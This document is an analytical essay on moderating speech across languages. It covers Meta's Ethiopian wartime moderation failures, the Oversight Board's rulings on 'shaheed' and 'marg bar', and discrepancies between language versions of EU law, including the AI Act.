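### The post by the Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau

On November 5, 2021, the Tigray regional government's communications office used its official page to urge the federal army to "turn its gun towards the fascist Abiy Ahmed group", that is, to turn on the prime minister. The post told soldiers to surrender if they hoped to live and warned that if the army refused, "the fate of the armed forces will be death". More than 300,000 people saw it.

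Ten users reported the post, and Meta's automated systems flagged it. Two Amharic-speaking reviewers found no violation and left it up. A temporary expert team that Meta had set up the day before then sent it to policy and subject specialists, who decided that it broke the rule against "statements of intent to commit high-severity violence". Meta removed the post about two days after it appeared and referred the case to the Oversight Board, which agreed with the removal in *Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* (2022).

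The reviewers' reasons are unknown, but the wording suggests one. In the quoted sentences, the government that directed the Tigrayan forces asks soldiers to change sides, then predicts their death without saying who will cause it. Coming from that government, the prediction was a threat, though from a bystander it would have been a gloomy forecast. A reviewer looking for a first-person threat such as "we will kill you" could understand every word and still miss this.

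The post was also hard to judge because Facebook's rule was not written for armies at war, which try to kill enemy soldiers and call on them to surrender. The laws of war permit both. Meta called the decision difficult because the post was official speech that might have warned people of coming violence. The Board considered the rule clear on these facts, but criticised Meta for saying too little about how it applies the rule in wars and what exceptions it makes. Some Board members wanted the laws of war to inform such decisions.

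A reviewer reading an equivalent threat in English might have made the same mistake, so translation is an unlikely main cause. The Board asked Meta to publish its crisis protocol and to consider a permanent team with enough expertise to handle posts throughout a conflict. Meta had described its expert teams as a "short-term solution", and by then the war had lasted a year. The Board made no recommendation about language in this case.

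In both cases, the first two reviewers spoke Amharic and agreed with each other, but more senior staff at Meta overruled them. The senior staff came closer to the Board's conclusion on the Tigrayan government's post, while the first reviewers came closer on the Raya Kobo post. A second review by specialists helps only if the specialists know what the first reviewers knew.

### What a fluent reader could miss

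In October 2021 Dejene Assefa, an activist with more than 120,000 followers, wrote that the war was "with those you grew up with, your neighbor", and promised victory to readers who could rid their forest of "these thorns". The Council on Foreign Relations describes the post as a call to take up arms against Tigrayans. Users shared it over 900 times before Facebook removed it, and copies stayed online.

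A moderator could find the English word for "thorns" in any dictionary, but also had to know who the neighbours were, and that clearing thorns from a forest meant driving those neighbours out or killing them. Adding "thorns" to a term list would only repeat the mistake made with "kalar" by flagging posts about gardening.

Interpreting one Facebook post about the Qimant, a minority in the Amhara region, required local knowledge as well as Amharic. On August 30, 2021, a user accused the Qimant residents of Aykel, a small town, of supporting the opposition forces. He wrote in Amharic that "the punishment has been imposed" and that "the clean-up continues". Two days later, attackers dragged 12 residents from their homes and killed them, according to Legalbrief's *Facebook aware of inflammatory Ethiopian posts* (2021). This sequence does not prove that the post caused the killings. But a moderator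 who knew about earlier violence against the Qimant would have had reason to treat "clean-up" as urgent. Without that knowledge, an Amharic speaker might have taken the word literally.

Political labels also changed meaning during the war. After the federal government declared the TPLF a terrorist organisation in May 2021, calling someone a TPLF supporter could expose them to arrest or attack, even though it looked like a political statement. Users accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region, of links to the TPLF and called him a "snake". Gathimba writes that some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. No single phrase in such a complaint need be a threat, but together they amounted to a call to attack him before he could escape. On November 3, 2021, three weeks after the first post,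 a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

A moderator who assumed that "TPLF" always meant Tigrayans would also remove legitimate criticism of the party and its army, but one who never read it that way would miss attacks on ordinary people whom the post's author accused of belonging to the party. Several people who commented on the Raya Kobo case raised this problem. Orgeret, Mutsvairo and colleagues (2026), in *Hashtags, Hatetags and social media campaigns in Ethiopia’s Tigray conflict*, coined the word "hatetags" for hashtags that campaigners on Twitter used to spread hostility. The words in a hashtag may be harmless, so a moderator has to know which campaign uses it.

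### How often people from the region disagreed

Researchers at DAIR and several universities tested how well people with this knowledge agree. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*, they worked with seven experts for four months to label 340 posts from a collection of 5.5 million on X, formerly Twitter. The experts, who included activists and journalists, spoke languages of the region such as Amharic and Tigrinya.

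The experts disagreed about 71% of the 340 sampled posts at first, and still disagreed about 40% after a structured discussion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*. The researchers concluded that moderators need deep cultural knowledge and familiarity with dialects as well as fluency. They criticised platforms for settling for "superficial cultural awareness" and skills in dominant languages, allAfrica's *Ethiopia* reports.

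The fall in disagreement after discussion fits this explanation. An expert who has missed an allusion can change a label when a colleague explains it. Missing knowledge is less likely to explain the disputes that remained, since the experts had by then told one another what they knew. In those cases, they probably disagreed about what counts as harmful, or how much risk a post has to carry before a platform should remove it. More language training wouldn't settle these disputes, though a more precise rule might settle some of them.

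Amharic speakers also disagreed often in a larger study, *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024). Eleven native speakers from varied ethnic and religious backgrounds sorted about 8,300 tweets into categories such as hateful, offensive and normal, with five people judging each tweet.

| Tweets | Share on which all five annotators agreed |
|---|---|
| All | 39% |
| Normal | 49% |
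| Hateful | 38% |
| Offensive | 31% |

The low figure for offensive tweets suggests that the annotators found it hard to tell rudeness from hate, although a single dissenter is enough to prevent agreement among all five. When two labels tied with two votes each, the researchers gave priority to "hate". This is a practical way to finish a dataset, but a classifier trained on it will learn the researchers' preference along with the annotators' judgements.

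Meta faces the same problem when it trains its Amharic classifier on moderators' decisions. If experts disagree about most wartime posts even when they have four months, one moderator's label is weak evidence of what a post means. Agreement between two moderators isn't much stronger evidence if they share a team and training. Meta would learn more if moderators also recorded their reasons.

### Translation, staffing, ranking and delay

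Untranslated or badly translated rules explain only a small part of Facebook's record in Ethiopia. They mainly affected users, because the moderators worked from guidance in English.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Part played by translation |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic speakers could not rely on the public rules | late and poor translation | the main cause |
| No Amharic or Oromo classifiers before October 2020 | late investment | none |
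| Meta restored the Raya Kobo post | failure to apply the rule on rumours | possibly some, through the English version of the post |
| Two reviewers left up the Tigrayan government's threat | missing context, or a rule unclear about war | probably little |
| The threat stayed online for two days | slow escalation | none |
| Facebook did not act on reports about Professor Meareg in time | slow response | none known |
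| Hateful posts reached large audiences | ranking, according to people suing Meta | none |

His family's experience is the clearest example of delay. According to TechMoran, his son says Facebook did not respond to reports about the posts until eight days after the killing, more than three weeks after the family first alerted the company. Facebook did not need a classifier to find these posts because people had already reported them.

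The evidence on ranking is less direct. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts to avoid hurting its measure of "meaningful social interactions", which it used to increase activity on the site. This would explain why a violent post could spread even when the company had doubts about it. But nobody outside Meta can say how many more people saw such posts because of the ranking system. In the Raya Kobo case, a minority of the Oversight Board complained that Meta doesn't provide the information needed to judge whether its design choices amplify posts.

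### The lawsuit in Kenya

The professor's son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on December 14, 2022. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International, joined him, as did the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the country's constitution. Tekle had received death threats on Facebook after writing about abuses by all sides in the war, and says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia. They sued in Kenya because Meta's contractor Sama then ran a centre in Nairobi that moderated Facebook posts for the region.

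Their main complaint is that Facebook's recommendation systems "prioritized and promoted" hateful and dangerous posts during the war, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024). They also accuse the company of moderating such posts too slowly or not at all. They want Facebook to stop hateful posts from going viral and to employ enough moderators with the necessary language skills and social and cultural understanding, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. They are also asking for two compensation funds totalling £1.8 billion, one of them for victims of hateful posts that Facebook was paid to promote, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports.

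Meta has so far mostly argued that the case does not belong in Kenya. It said that it is not registered and has no staff or infrastructure there, that its contract with Sama ended in March 2023, and that the alleged harm happened outside Kenya to people who are not Kenyan. It also said that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to be heard in American courts. The fullest account of these arguments is Global Freedom of Expression's *TEKLE FISSEHA MENGISTU AND KATIBA INSTITUTE AND 1 OTHERS VS GLOBAL WITNESS* (2025). On its conduct in Ethiopia, Meta has said publicly that it invests heavily in moderation and works with local partners. One Ethiopian partner said that Facebook staff responded to a report by saying they were not "arbiters of truth".

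In April 2025 the High Court refused to dismiss the case. It held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because the Nairobi centre was operating when the petitioners sued. It asked the chief justice to appoint at least three judges to decide whether a company can be liable when its AI systems amplify harmful posts, and whether those systems discriminate between regions. The second question could involve Meta's weaker coverage of Ethiopian languages. Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025).

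By November 2026, the court had not ruled on any of the claims about the killing or Facebook's algorithms. It had scheduled a hearing for November 12 on Meta's objections to new evidence the petitioners wanted to add. Gathimba writes that the truce in Tigray had collapsed by then. DAIR's *Social Media Platforms Are Spreading Violent Warmongering Content Encouraging All-Out War* warns of a new wave of posts, this time calling for all-out war between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

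## "Shaheed" and "marg bar"

Meta's Amharic moderators had to work out from context whether a word was a threat, but for the Arabic word "shaheed", Meta told moderators to disregard context. It equated the word with the English "martyr", took "martyr" as praise, and removed posts that applied "shaheed" to anyone it had designated as dangerous. It similarly equated the Persian slogan "marg bar" with "death to". A bilingual dictionary would support both translations, but Meta drew conclusions from the English that often did not hold for the original phrases.

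### From "shaheed" to "martyr" to praise

"Shaheed" comes from an Arabic root meaning to see or witness, and many other languages have borrowed it. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an advisory opinion from March 2024, describes its use for soldiers who die for their country, people who die while performing a religious duty, and victims of accidents, disasters and political violence. It is also a first name and a surname. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the Muslims whom Brenton Tarrant murdered in Christchurch. Terrorist organisations also use the word to honour members who died carrying out attacks.

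Meta told the Board that English had "no direct equivalent", but its rule depended on one. The reasoning behind a removal went like this:

1. A post calls someone "shaheed".
2. Meta has designated that person as dangerous, or the person belonged to a designated group.
3. "Shaheed" means "martyr".
4. A martyr is someone who suffered or died for a justified cause, so the post praises the person.
5. Meta forbids praise of designated people, so moderators remove the post.

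English speakers rarely call someone a martyr unless they sympathise with the cause, so the word is a fairly reliable sign of praise. That inference fails in many Arabic or Urdu posts, where "shaheed" can be a customary title for someone who has died and may reveal little about the writer's opinion of what that person did.

According to the Board, Meta would remove, for example, a government press release that confirmed a designated person's death and used the title "shaheed", or a human rights defender's account of how a state had summarily executed such a person. Meta would also remove a resident's complaint about the condition of a road if the road's name included "shaheed" and a designated person's name. Meta's usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply to the word. Each removal also brought a "severe" strike, which leads to suspension faster than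 an ordinary strike.

Moderators could also be wrong about whom a post referred to. The rule covered only people Meta had designated, but *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026), a report for the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, found that Meta also removed posts about other people. In one, a man paid tribute to his mother, who died after Israel struck his relatives' homes in Gaza, and recalled someone telling him to say goodbye to her in "the martyrs' tent". The Oversight Board thought that banning the word in some posts discouraged moderators from looking closely at others.

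Arabic-speaking users could hardly have known the rule. The only public hint was the example "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr", in which Meta's Arabic version used "shaheed" for "martyr". Readers could learn from it not to honour a bomber, but not that the rule also applied to news reports. Meta deleted the example in December 2023 but kept the rule, so for some months moderators enforced a ban that the public rules no longer mentioned.

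As written, the rule applied equally to every translation of "martyr" and covered everyone on Meta's list, which includes drug traffickers and hate groups as well as Islamist organisations. But Arabic speakers use "shaheed" much more often than English speakers use "martyr", so Meta removed more of their posts under it.

### What Meta asked the Oversight Board

Meta knew that it was removing harmless posts. It began a review in 2020, consulted more than 40 organisations and individuals, and could not settle on a replacement. In February 2023, Meta asked the Board for guidance and offered three possibilities:

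- keep removing every post that called a designated person "shaheed";
- allow the word if the post had a permitted purpose, such as news reporting or academic debate, and contained no other praise and no "signal of violence", such as a picture of a weapon;
- allow the word, whatever the post's purpose, unless the post contained other praise or a signal of violence.

If moderators had to establish a permitted purpose first, they would remove posts by default, whereas a rule that had them look only for praise or violence would leave posts up unless they found one of these. Meta expected the permitted-purpose rule to be much harder to build, and the Board concluded that it would require more human review and cause more mistakes.

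According to Meta, "shaheed" probably accounts for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, but the opinion doesn't include the number of removals. The Oversight Board later wrote that "millions of users" had lost content unfairly, though some of its members had objected that nobody had adequate data on how many removals were wrong.

The Board had nearly finished its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. It delayed publication to see whether the war changed how people used "shaheed". Researchers working for the Board reviewed more than 12,000 public posts and found two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the posts that used the word described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any designated group or person. The researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, so their result is weak evidence about the ones it removed. Meta, which could also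 see the removed posts, told the Board it had found no change in how people used or understood the word.

### The argument for the ban

The ban is quick to apply, because a moderator only has to spot the word and check a name against a list. Two moderators in different offices should reach the same decision, and a program can apply the rule to millions of posts. Some people who call an attacker "shaheed" mean to glorify the attack, and the ban catches their posts even when they add no other praise.

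A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or allow the word only for permitted purposes. Some argued that terrorist organisations use the word to honour killers, that this can draw in recruits, and that the danger justified restricting free expression. Others preferred to err on the side of safety while data on both the harm and the wrongful removals was so poor. CyberWell's *Shaheed* explains that the group, which monitors antisemitism online, had sent the Board its own analysis of posts. CyberWell was among several organisations worried about recruitment and violence against Jews.

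The majority replied that no research had shown that the word causes violence, although individual attackers have wanted to die as martyrs. Meta would still remove incitement, support for designated groups and explicit glorification under its other rules.

The ban's consistency is also less valuable than it looks. Removing the complaint about the road would pass an audit that compared moderators' decisions with the guidance, so Meta could have recorded high accuracy for a rule that it admitted was removing harmless speech.

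### The signals of violence

The Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word as a violation by itself. Moderators should remove a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" only if it breaks another rule or contains a signal of violence. Meta had proposed six signals, borrowed from its internal guidance on threats, and the Board cut them to three:

| Signal proposed by Meta | Board's recommendation |
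|---|---|
| A picture of a weapon | keep |
| A stated intention to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so | keep |
| A reference to a known violent incident | keep only for events that Meta has designated, such as terrorist attacks |
| Military language | drop as too broad |
| A reference to arson, looting or other destruction | drop as too broad |
| Intentions or calls to commit violence against people | drop, because another rule already forbids them |

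Moderators can look for these signals without guessing at the writer's opinion, so the new rule keeps some of the ban's simplicity. But the Board also restored the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, even for posts with a signal of violence, because newspapers often illustrate a militant's death with a photograph of him holding a gun. A moderator has to decide whether such a post is news or a tribute, and the Board accepted that this makes the rule harder to apply.

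Meta could still remove some innocent posts, because it also removes references to designated people when the user's intent is unclear. If someone posted a photo of a protest where placards call a designated man "shaheed", without a clear caption, Meta could remove the post under that rule without relying on the word.

The Board also warned Meta not to apply its conclusions automatically to "martyr" and all its translations, since the English word varies less in meaning than "shaheed". Meta would have to examine the corresponding terms in each language.

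Meta at first hesitated to drop half its signals. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that staff tested the revised guidance on real posts from the markets where the word is common. In July 2024, Meta concluded that the Board's three signals captured "the most potentially harmful content" without restricting speech too much, and agreed to adopt them. It did not publish how many posts it had tested or the results by market.

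Meta refused to publish even the total number of people and groups on its list, arguing that readers might misinterpret the figure. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, had already criticised the company's first response as vague. It also objected that Meta still would not disclose which people it had designated or which phrases it had banned completely. Without the list, users can't always tell whether calling a particular person "shaheed" is risky.

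### The effect of the new rule

Meta has since changed its policy, and the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits it with "effectively ending the blanket ban". Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing "shaheed" among those with over 50,000 views. The policy change probably contributed to this rise, but the count includes every use of the word, even for people the ban never covered, and events in the news also affect how often people write it.

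Cristiano's report includes 17 cases involving "shaheed", out of 3,520 that users submitted between 2021 and 2025. The researchers judged 12 of the 17 decisions unfair, and found no case after July 2024 in which Meta acted because of the word. This is encouraging, but the researchers could have missed later cases because only about 18% of all submissions included a screenshot of the content Meta had acted on.

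One post in the report may be such a case. In April 2025, the news outlet Ramallah News posted about the funeral in Nablus of "martyr Hamza Khmash" (Cristiano's translation from the Arabic). Meta removed the post but restored it after an appeal. The Arabic probably used "shaheed", but Meta may have removed the post for another reason.

### "Marg bar Khamenei"

In July 2022, a user posted a cartoon of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. His beard formed a fist around a chained and blindfolded woman in a hijab. The Persian caption said "marg bar" the "anti-women" government and its "filthy leader". "Marg bar" literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters commonly use it to mean "down with". The looser meaning fits the caption better because a government can't literally be killed.

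Another user reported the post as hate speech, and a moderator removed it as a threat. Meta barred the author from posting anything for seven days and from posting in groups for 30. Its software then closed the author's appeal without a review. According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), Meta restored the post in August, after the Board took up the case. By then the government's "National Day of Hijab and Chastity", around which its critics organise protests, had passed.

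Meta usually allows people to write "death to" someone, because it considers that death "is not itself a method of violence". But its internal guidance made an exception for "high-risk" people, whose confidential categories included heads of state, journalists and activists. Moderators had to remove any post that said "death to" a high-risk person, whatever the context. The Board found that the moderator had followed this guidance, so neither poor Persian nor carelessness explains the removal. Facebook's public rules had been available in Persian for five months, but they did not mention the exception.

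The same guidance would have required a moderator to remove an English post that said "death to" a president. But it did more damage outside English, as did the rule behind the "ta-yote" removal. "Marg bar" is an ordinary protest chant in Iran, while an English-speaking protester would write "down with", which Meta allows against anyone.

Meta understood the slogan. It had temporarily allowed "death to Khamenei" during fuel protests in 2019 and during an election and water protests in 2021. In May 2022, it told its internal teams to remove the slogan without giving the user a strike. Ordinary moderators could not withhold the strike, so most users whose posts they removed still got one.

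In September 2022, protests spread across Iran after Jina Mahsa Amini died in police custody following her arrest for wearing an "improper" hijab. Meta then allowed Iranians to post "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother" but did not issue a new allowance for the "marg bar" slogan, even though the first statement is a far more direct threat if taken literally. Meta said it had become cautious about such allowances after public criticism for permitting "death to" statements in an earlier crisis.

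The Board ruled that the post contained a political slogan and no credible threat. But it did not want Meta to translate "marg bar" as "down with" everywhere. "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be much more dangerous, because Iran's previous supreme leader had called for the novelist's death in a religious ruling and someone had recently tried to kill him. For heads of state, the Board asked moderators to consider how people normally use the phrase, whether the post criticises a government, and whether there are protests or restrictions on dissent.

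Meta had some reason to be cautious about heads of state. Khamenei was at high risk, though from foreign militaries rather than from Iranians posting cartoons. The United States and Israel killed him in 2026, on the first day of their war with Iran.

After the Board's decision, Meta accepted in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* that the slogan was "an integral part of political speech" in the protests and unlikely to cause physical harm by itself. Instagram posts with "marg bar Khamenei" later rose by 29%, according to a summary of the Board's December 2025 report in mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). As with "shaheed", Meta's new guidance may explain only part of the rise, since people chant and post the slogan more during protests.

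### Arabic and Hebrew

After fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups in May 2021, Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its conduct. *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (The Intercept, 2026) quotes BSR's 2022 finding that Arabic content had "greater over-enforcement" per user. BSR found more under-enforcement in Hebrew. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

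BSR also found that Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Spoken Arabic varies so much that a Moroccan can have trouble following an Iraqi, and many people write on social media much the way they speak. A reviewer from elsewhere might miss a joke or an idiom in a post from Gaza. Sending posts to people who know the dialect would reduce such mistakes, but it would not have helped with "shaheed", because Arabic speakers everywhere know that word and the old rule required even reviewers who shared the writer's dialect to remove it.

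Part of the imbalance comes from Meta's list of designated groups, which includes everyone on the relevant US government lists. Meta's rules therefore restrict praise of Hamas and Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which people discuss largely in Arabic and Persian, but not praise of the Israeli or American armed forces. Better translation and better-matched reviewers would not remove this difference.

Of the cases in Cristiano's report where the researchers could identify the rule, 57% fell under the policy on dangerous organisations. The cases came from people who believed Meta had wronged them, and the report has no comparable set of Hebrew posts. It shows which rule Palestinian users complain about most often, but not how much more often Meta makes mistakes in Arabic than in Hebrew.

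The policy can also block news from a designated group that is about to take power. In December 2024, an automated system removed an Arabic post within minutes because it quoted a speech by Ahmed al-Sharaa, leader of the Syrian armed group HTS. His forces captured Damascus the next day, so Syrians had good reason to want to know what he was saying. But this case was harder than the complaint about the road because, according to the Oversight Board, the quoted passage told his fighters to save their bullets for "the chests of your enemy". The Board also reports that Meta later said the post broke its rule against incitement as well.

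During the 2026 war, Israel asked Meta to remove posts that mourned Khamenei, supported Iran's attacks or showed where Iranian missiles had landed. The Intercept reports that Meta complied in some cases, but its grounds for doing so are unclear. Meta said it judges every report by its own policies, regardless of who sends it.

Persian has borrowed "shaheed" from Arabic, so some of the mourners may well have used it, though The Intercept does not give the wording of their posts. Under the rule Meta adopted in 2024, the word alone would not justify removing their posts. Outsiders can't check how well moderators and classifiers follow that rule in Persian or Arabic, because Meta has declined to publish accuracy figures by language.

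## European Union law in many equally valid languages

Meta settles conflicts between translations of its rules by treating the US English version as the correct one. The European Union, by contrast, publishes its laws in 24 official languages, and every version has the same legal force, so a court can't dismiss the Maltese text as a bad translation of the English. Lawyers call these versions "equally authentic". When two versions differ in meaning, judges have to find one meaning that applies to both.

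### How an EU law gets its language versions

Most EU laws still begin in one language. Officials at the European Commission, which proposes legislation, usually write the draft in English, and the Commission's translators produce the other versions. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then negotiate changes, also mostly in English. The Council marks its documents with the language of the original. The Council of the European Union's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026), the French text of a June 2026 note on changes to the AI Act, is marked "(OR. en)".

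After the negotiators agree, lawyer-linguists check the text. They are trained lawyers who usually work in their native language, and they look for differences in legal effect as well as wording. If translating a sentence means choosing between two meanings, they can ask what the negotiators intended and have the English changed too. Facebook had no such step when it wrote the rule that failed on the Burmese word "ta-yote".

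The European Parliament voted on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, on March 13, 2024. It issued a corrected text on April 16, the *Rectificatif à la position du Parlement européen arrêtée en première lecture* (2024), and the EU published the act on July 12. Language checks account for only part of the four months between the vote and publication.

Whom a law binds also depends on the languages it has been published in. In the Skoma-Lux case of 2007, the EU's Court of Justice held that Czech authorities could not enforce EU customs rules against a wine importer because the EU had not yet published them in Czech. By that standard, Meta could not have applied its stricter default for ambiguous posts to Urdu readers until it updated the Urdu text.

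### Stauder and the butter coupons

In February 1969 the Commission allowed member states to sell surplus butter cheaply to people on welfare. Buyers needed a coupon, so that the butter would not go to anyone else. The Community, the EU's predecessor, had four official languages at the time, and the versions described the coupon differently:

| Version | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| German | *auf ihren Namen ausgestellter Gutschein* | coupon issued in their names |
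| Dutch | *op naam gestelde bon* | coupon made out in a name |
| French | *bon individualisé* | individualised coupon |
| Italian | *buono individualizzato* | individualised coupon |

A coupon with a serial number would satisfy the French and Italian texts. Germany followed the German text and issued cards with the holder's name and address on a stub. Shopkeepers could accept only coupons still attached to the stub. Erich Stauder, who lived in Ulm and received benefits for people disabled in the war, objected to having to reveal his name to a shopkeeper and sued the city. A court in Stuttgart asked the Court of Justice whether such a requirement was compatible with the general principles of Community law.

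The judges first had to decide what the requirement was. *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Stauder, Case 29/69 (12 November 1969)* explains that they could not read any version in isolation, because the decision had to mean the same thing in every member state. They looked for the drafters' intention and aim in the light of all four texts. The versions were split two against two, so a majority could not settle the question. The judges reasoned that the drafters could not have wanted stricter obligations in some countries than in others, so "the most liberal interpretation must prevail" as long as it still achieved the aim. A numbered coupon could keep butter from the wrong buyers without revealing to the shopkeeper who was on welfare.

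The drafting history supported this reading. An earlier draft had required a coupon detached from a card that gave the buyer's identity. A committee removed those words in January 1969, but nobody adjusted the German and Dutch versions, so the translators may have translated the earlier draft correctly. The Commission corrected both texts in July 1969, while the case was pending, and backdated the change to February. Meta made a similar mistake with its Urdu rule on dangerous organisations when it changed the English and did not update part of the translation.

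The court ruled that the decision neither required nor prohibited names on coupons, which may have been less than Stauder had hoped for. Germany could keep its cards under Community law, but it could no longer claim that this law required them.

### "Ought to" and "doivent"

The International Court of Justice in The Hague, which settles disputes between states, faced a similar problem with its own Statute. Arizona had arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, without telling them that they could ask the German consulate for help. According to vLex's *International Court of Justice*, the brothers learned of this right only in 1992, apparently from other German prisoners. By then, American procedural rules prevented them from using it to challenge their convictions. Arizona executed Karl on February 24, 1999. Germany went to the court on March 2, the day before Walter's execution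 date. The next morning the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution, but Arizona executed Walter that day.

Whether the United States had broken the law depended on Article 41 of the Statute, which lets the court indicate temporary measures. The English text describes these as measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken".

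In *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the International Court of Justice treated the English and French texts of its statute as equally authentic. It applied a rule from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that if ordinary interpretation does not remove a difference between texts, the meaning that best reconciles them should be adopted, given the treaty's object and purpose. The court exists to settle disputes by binding decisions, and it could not do so if one side were free to destroy the subject of the case before the judgment. The judges therefore held that the court's interim orders to preserve the parties' rights are binding, and that the United States had breached the order in this case.

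Looking to purpose led to the lighter obligation in Stauder and the heavier one in LaGrand, so a reader who finds a conflict between two versions can't assume that the milder text wins. Both courts also needed time to rule. Stauder waited about five months for an answer after the Stuttgart court referred his case, and the judgment on Walter LaGrand's execution came more than two years after his death.

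### The AI Act's terms in five languages

Under the AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. A "deployer" uses an AI system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Fabiano (2025) explains in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* that "operator" is the collective term for six roles, including provider, deployer and importer.

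| English | German | French | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deployer | *Betreiber* | *déployeur* | *responsable del despliegue* | *deployer* |
| operator | *Akteur* | *opérateur* | *operador* | *operatore* |
| safety, public security | *Sicherheit, öffentliche Sicherheit* | *sûreté, sécurité publique* | *seguridad, seguridad pública* | *sicurezza* |
| deep fake | *Deepfake* | *hypertrucage* | *ultrasuplantación*, later *ultrafalsificación* | *deep fake* |

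In everyday German, a *Betreiber* is whoever runs a power station, a restaurant or a website. If a bank in Frankfurt uses a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, the bank is the *Betreiber* under the definition in the EU's AI regulation, which Ukrow (2025) reproduces in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*. The bank's staff might suppose from the everyday meaning that the developer is the *Betreiber*.

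The French *déployeur* is an unfamiliar noun formed from the verb for "deploy", and it suggests the people who install a system more than the organisation that later uses it. The Spanish term means "person responsible for the deployment", which could be a project manager. It also resembles *responsable del tratamiento*, the Spanish name for the organisation that controls personal data under EU privacy law, although the same organisation doesn't always have both roles. The Italian version uses the English word. Readers who know no English learn nothing from it, but they are less likely to guess its meaning wrongly and skip the definition.

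The four definitions match closely, so a lawyer who reads them should reach the same result in each language. The names matter more to a shop owner or a head teacher who skims a summary of the act to see which duties apply.

"Safety" usually refers to protection from accidents and "security" to protection from attacks, but German, Spanish and Italian commonly use one word for both. The act's definition of "systemic risk", which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, lists effects on "safety" and "public security" as separate items. The German and Spanish versions use the same noun for both items and distinguish them by the adjective "public", so a reader could take "public security" for a special case of "safety".

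The French text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) does separate safety and security here, with *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité publique* for public security. But it translates "safety component" as *composant de sécurité*, so *sécurité* means safety in one definition and security in another. The list in the Italian text (European Union, 2024) has the single item *sicurezza* where the other versions have two items. This probably makes little practical difference, because the definition also covers harm to "society as a whole", but an Italian reader can't tell from this text that the lawmakers listed safety and security separately.

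### Published corrections to the AI Act

The German definition of a "biometric categorisation system", which sorts people into groups by their physical features, lacked the word *nicht* ("not"). The English version exempts a system if it is a minor part of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, as a filter that lets shoppers try on glasses on screen might be. Without *nicht*, the German definition covered only the systems that the English version exempts and left out systems built to sort people.

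This mattered because the act bans using biometric categorisation to infer someone's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, but the Official Journal of the European Union didn't publish the German correction, *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), until October 9. A company that relied on the German text in those eight months could have concluded that the ban didn't cover its product. A court following Stauder would have compared the French, Spanish and Italian versions, which all have "unless" there, and rejected that conclusion.

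The corrected German sentence still isn't quite right, because *nicht* now applies only to the first condition. Read literally, the definition covers systems that are not a minor part of another service and that are strictly necessary for technical reasons, which would exclude most of the systems the lawmakers had in mind.

The same correction replaced *Betreiber* in two places where the English has "operators". *Betreiber* is the normal German word for "operator", but the act already used it for "deployer". One of the two places was a rule that exempts older high-risk systems from the act unless their design changes significantly. The uncorrected German seemed to exempt deployers but not providers. The French text has a similar inconsistency in one of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. The recital calls operators *exploitants*, a word for people who run a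 business or a plant, although the defined term is *opérateurs*. The French correction of September 2025 fixed only a stray plural elsewhere.

The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) lists corrections to nine language versions in that round. Further corrections followed in December 2025 and March 2026. These are some of the errors that could have misled a reader:

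| Version | Error | What a reader might conclude | Council document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | a provider "has" an AI system, instead of "has it developed" | owning a system and selling it under one's own name is enough | September 2025 |
| Spanish | "ultra-impersonation" for "deep fake" | a fake video of an explosion doesn't count | September 2025 |
| Hungarian | "serious unexpected event" for "serious incident" | companies needn't report a failure they had foreseen | September 2025 |
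| Dutch | "not" missing from a recital | online spaces count as public spaces "because they are not physical spaces" | December 2025 |
| Czech | "users" for "providers" | customers, not the provider, must keep a system's logs under this article | March 2026 |

The Swedish mistake probably came directly from the English, where "has an AI system developed" looks like simple possession until the last word. The Dutch mistake is easy to notice because the sentence contradicts itself. The Czech mistake is more dangerous because the sentence makes sense but names the wrong party, so a reader would have had to check another language version or the rest of the act to suspect anything.

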